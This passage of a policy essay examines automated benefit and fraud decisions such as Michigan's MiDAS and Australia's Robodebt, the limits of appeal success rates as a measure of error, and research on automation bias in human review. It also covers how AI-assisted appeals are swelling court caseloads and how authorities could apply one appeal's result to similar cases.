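Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked and treated a failure to reply as grounds for an accusation. The agency could add a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment and then seize wages and tax refunds.

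Few figures on appeals are available, but those from Michigan suggest that many of the state's automated fraud accusations were wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state's auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The auditor also found that the agency's notices in 2014 were so poor that people could not appeal in time. Boing Boing (2016) reported that when the agency reviewed its own accusations, it found that 93% of the first batch, more than 20,000 accusations, were false. The review caught errors that appeals had missed because it covered people who had never complained.

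Getting compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state spent years arguing that they could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The money went to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr 2024) describes the terms.

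They were a small share of the people the software had accused. The settlement excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken more than six months before the lawsuit (Michigan Public, 2022). Someone who lost her tax refund in 2014 because of the same fault got nothing from it. To sue in time, she would have had to know within months that a program had made the accusation.

### What appeal rates prove

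The success rate on appeal is not a system's error rate, because it covers only the people who appealed. Suppose 10% of refused people appeal, 80% of those win, and the appeals body is always right. Then 8% of all refusals were appealed and wrong, and 2% were appealed and right. The other 90% were never appealed, so the true share of wrongful refusals could be anything from 8% to 98%.

If a share *a* of refused people appeal and a share *w* of those win, the share of wrongful refusals lies between *a* × *w* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *w*). The range narrows only as more people appeal.

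Real figures are very close to these. Private insurers run health plans for many older Americans under a government programme called Medicare Advantage, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of refusals that were at least partly wrong therefore lies between 9.6% and 97.9%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. KFF's data do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

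Lawyers suing the insurer UnitedHealth have mistaken the reversal rate on appeal for the overall error rate. They allege that a program it used to predict how long patients need nursing care has an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures alone, the error rate could be as low as 0.18%, if every refusal that patients didn't appeal was correct. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anyone's coverage.

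Appeals also often succeed when people make the decisions. Officials decide claims for the Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit, with the help of a human assessor's report, and claimants have won roughly two-thirds of tribunal hearings in recent years. In Australia, around the start of Robodebt, the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 appealed benefit debts and varied another 132, about 40% in total, according to Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal*. Green Left is a socialist newspaper that opposed the scheme, and its figures cover every kind of benefit debt.

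Court outcomes are even harder to interpret, because authorities settle many of the cases they expect to lose, and those never reach a judgment. *Who Wins and Who Loses Before the Administrative Court?* (Graham, 2025) found that private parties won 33.5% of the English cases in a dataset of judgments.

As the Supreme Court noted in *Mathews*, some reversals also reflect new evidence and not a careless first decision.

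Robodebt shows how misleading the lower limit can be. The tribunal rejected income averaging about once for every 1,000 people billed. Going by the number of those rulings, an official would have concluded that at least 0.1% of the debts lacked a legal basis. The government later admitted that all the debts that relied on averaging alone lacked one. Huq and others who prefer inspections to appeals are right that the number of successful challenges measures almost nothing except how many people challenged. But the tribunal's reasons were correct from the first case, and anyone who had read one of Carney's decisions would have known that the method was unlawful for everybody.

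### Whether reviewers catch a system's errors

Michigan's figures also allow a rough comparison between accusations made by software alone and those involving staff. Robert Charette reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that MiDAS had made 40,195 accusations by itself, of which 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may well have stopped some false accusations, but cases weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so part of the gap could reflect easier cases. Even the lower error rate is too high for staff involvement to count as much of a safeguard.

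In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They gave participants a prediction and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. This counts against the idea that people defer to machines in particular, but it doesn't show that they notice mistakes, since they may trust experts too much as well.

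In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice when an AI system is wrong. They had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was not. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

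Evidence from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the staff's decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

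The most likely explanation for the difference is that the hotline staff had more information to check the AI against. The radiologists had only the same image as the supposed AI system, while the hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found something similar when they combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better at the task than the AI.

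Oversight and appeal differ in the information the official has. An official who signs the housing refusal sees the score and the file it came from, much like a radiologist who sees a model's prediction and the scan behind it. An official who hears the appeal also has the tenancy agreement and the applicant's account of whose debt it was. Green's doubts about human oversight therefore apply fully to the official who signs and much less to the one who hears the appeal. Huq's worry that reviewers will create as many mistakes as they correct is most plausible when the applicant brings nothing new and only hopes for a more lenient official.

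Researchers have also tried to make reviewers more careful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted many, and they liked the stricter designs least.

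Requiring extra work from reviewers can also lead them to accept more errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues tested 2,784 people on a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. This supports the worry that officials will agree with a model too readily if they have to write an explanation only when they override it.

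None of these studies took place in a benefits office, and most used simpler tools than the language models that officials now have. They still give a city a reason to let the official who hears an appeal read the file and the applicant's evidence, and write down a result, before seeing the score. The evidence for explanations and warnings is weaker.

### Appeals that cost almost nothing to write

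Critics of individual rights have long argued that the people who most need to appeal have the most trouble doing it. Language models have made appealing easier for anyone with a phone. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have also drastically increased the workload of many courts and complaint bodies.

The clearest numbers come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers. It received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023, then about 40,000, then 44,000, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in the year to June 2026. Its president, Adam Hatcher, said that AI was the principal cause and that this was "the only reasonable inference". Tomlinson and Meers (2026), who report the figures in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, are more cautious, noting that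 nobody has established how the effect works. AI could be helping people write claims or telling them that they have one, and there could be other causes.

In England, people brought 2,630 claims for judicial review in the first half of 2026, according to Guy and Tomlinson's *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026). At that rate, the year's total would be 5,260, 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who runs the Administrative Court, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to help them file claims. Growth is largest in claims outside immigration and crime, including those about housing and social security. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman told a House of Commons committee that it can see the use of AI tools in its casework and that its backlog is rising.

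These institutions see only the complaints that people send. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, looked at people who ask a chatbot first. It found that AI is more likely to talk an unhappy client out of complaining than into it (Rose 2026, in *LeO*). If the same were true of benefits claimants, chatbots would be discouraging some weak appeals and possibly some good ones, and the courts would not see them.

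It is also unclear whether the new cases are worse. Local Government Lawyer's *Number of judicial review applications at “highest” since 2017, Government data shows* reports that 170 of the English claims filed in the last quarter of 2025 had reached the stage where a judge decides whether to let them proceed, and that judges called 21 of them, about one in eight, totally without merit. Mr Justice Kimblin blamed arguments taken from AI for an unsustainable growth in public law cases, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court Judge raises concerns over litigants in person*. Judges have good reason to object when they have to check invented case law in a family's claim, but their complaints are weak evidence of how many claimants were in the right.

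Suppose AI triples the city's appeals in the housing example from 160 to 480 a year. If a review costs $150 and a wrongful refusal costs the tenant $3,000, the extra 320 reviews pay for themselves as long as at least 16 of them correct a wrongful refusal. That is 5 in 100, the same threshold that the *Mathews* factors gave for hearings. A city with 200 wrongful refusals a year would probably pass that test easily. More appeals would also help its inspectors estimate the share of refusals that are wrongful. If 30% of refused people appealed and 60% of them won, that share would lie between 18% and 88%, which is still a wide range but narrower than 8% to 98%.

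Delay is the greater danger. If the city has staff for only 160 reviews a year, 480 appeals leave a backlog of 320 by the end of the year, and someone who appeals in December will wait two years for an answer about that month's rent. Waits can also differ widely between agencies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that in Australia, in the year to May 2024, the median tribunal case took 16 weeks against Services Australia, which pays benefits, and 127 weeks against the immigration department.

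Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* explains that since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare documents for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it and check the contents. A duty to check is reasonable where an invented case can waste an opponent's money. It would be a mistake to copy that duty for benefits appeals, because the useful part of an appeal letter is usually one sentence and a payslip. A form with the question "Which fact is wrong, and what shows it?" would get that sentence from people with or without a chatbot, and an official could read it in a minute.

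Authorities can also use AI to work faster. A working group of Britain's Administrative Justice Council recommends software that checks whether an appeal is eligible, flags missing evidence and suggests what sort of hearing it needs, according to the Law Society Gazette. Eastern Eye reports that British immigration judges have trained on a version of Microsoft's Copilot that outlines and summarises cases, and that the backlog of asylum appeals has nearly doubled in a year. Australia's new tribunal has a stricter code of conduct, which bars non-judicial members from using generative AI to decide cases.

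Using software to sort and chase documents seems safer than using it to summarise evidence. If software summarises an asylum interview for the first official and similar software summarises the file for the judge, both summaries may leave out the same beating the claimant described, and the appeal will then confirm a mistake it was meant to catch. If the software only reports that the claimant sent no medical evidence, the judge can check whether that is true.

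### Correcting everyone at once

Reopening similar cases after one successful appeal is cheaper than waiting for each person to appeal. If all 60 tenants the city refused because of previous tenants' debts appealed, reviewing their cases one by one would cost $9,000. Once one of them had won, a clerk could find and reopen the other 59 cases in an afternoon.

Robodebt is evidence that a government can correct errors on a national scale once it accepts that it was wrong. The government had taken money from 381,000 people and undertook to return it, although hardly any of them had won a case. The tribunal had been unable to bring this about in 424 decisions.

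It would be useful to make one successful challenge count for others without waiting for a change of mind. In 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that most of the four Australian agencies it examined had no agency-wide method for learning from tribunal rulings, least of all from cases that ended in a settlement. It wants senior officials to receive quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns their agency's decisions, with the themes of those rulings. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) suggests that AI could help authorities learn from appeals, since agencies often repeat an error and leave tribunals to deal with it case by case. A language model could today read 13,000 rulings a year and sort them by the reason the agency lost, with a person checking the groups it finds.

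A newer Australian dispute shows that knowing about the rulings would not be enough. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on apportionment, another method of dividing up income, which the Department of Social Services had used to calculate debts. In October the department announced that it would keep reviewing those debts under its own reading of the law. It did so openly this time, which is an improvement. The tribunal, which had gained new powers that month, proposed that an advisory council examine the matter as a "systemic issue" (Administrative Review Tribunal (2024)). The council can report on the problem but cannot decide what anybody owes.

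An authority is sometimes right to resist applying one successful appeal to everyone else. A tribunal member can misread a statute, and applying a bad ruling to thousands of people would multiply the error. Some appeals also succeed on facts particular to the applicant. If she wins because her overtime ended last week, the city has nothing to correct for anybody else. And some corrections would hurt people as well as help them, since a better way of matching debts will also find debts that the old one missed. The city should pay the people it wrongly refused and leave alone the grants it made by mistake, at least for the months already paid. Otherwise, every tenant will have a reason to hope that nobody appeals.

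A legislature could deal with the first problem by giving an authority three months to follow or appeal any decision it loses on a ground that could affect other people, and barring it from using the disputed method against anyone else if it does neither. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement wrote that much of the hardship would have been avoided if the government had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed them to a court. Carney gave his first decision in March 2017, so under this rule the government would have had to defend averaging in public by June of that year or stop using it. It already had legal advice that the method was unlawful.
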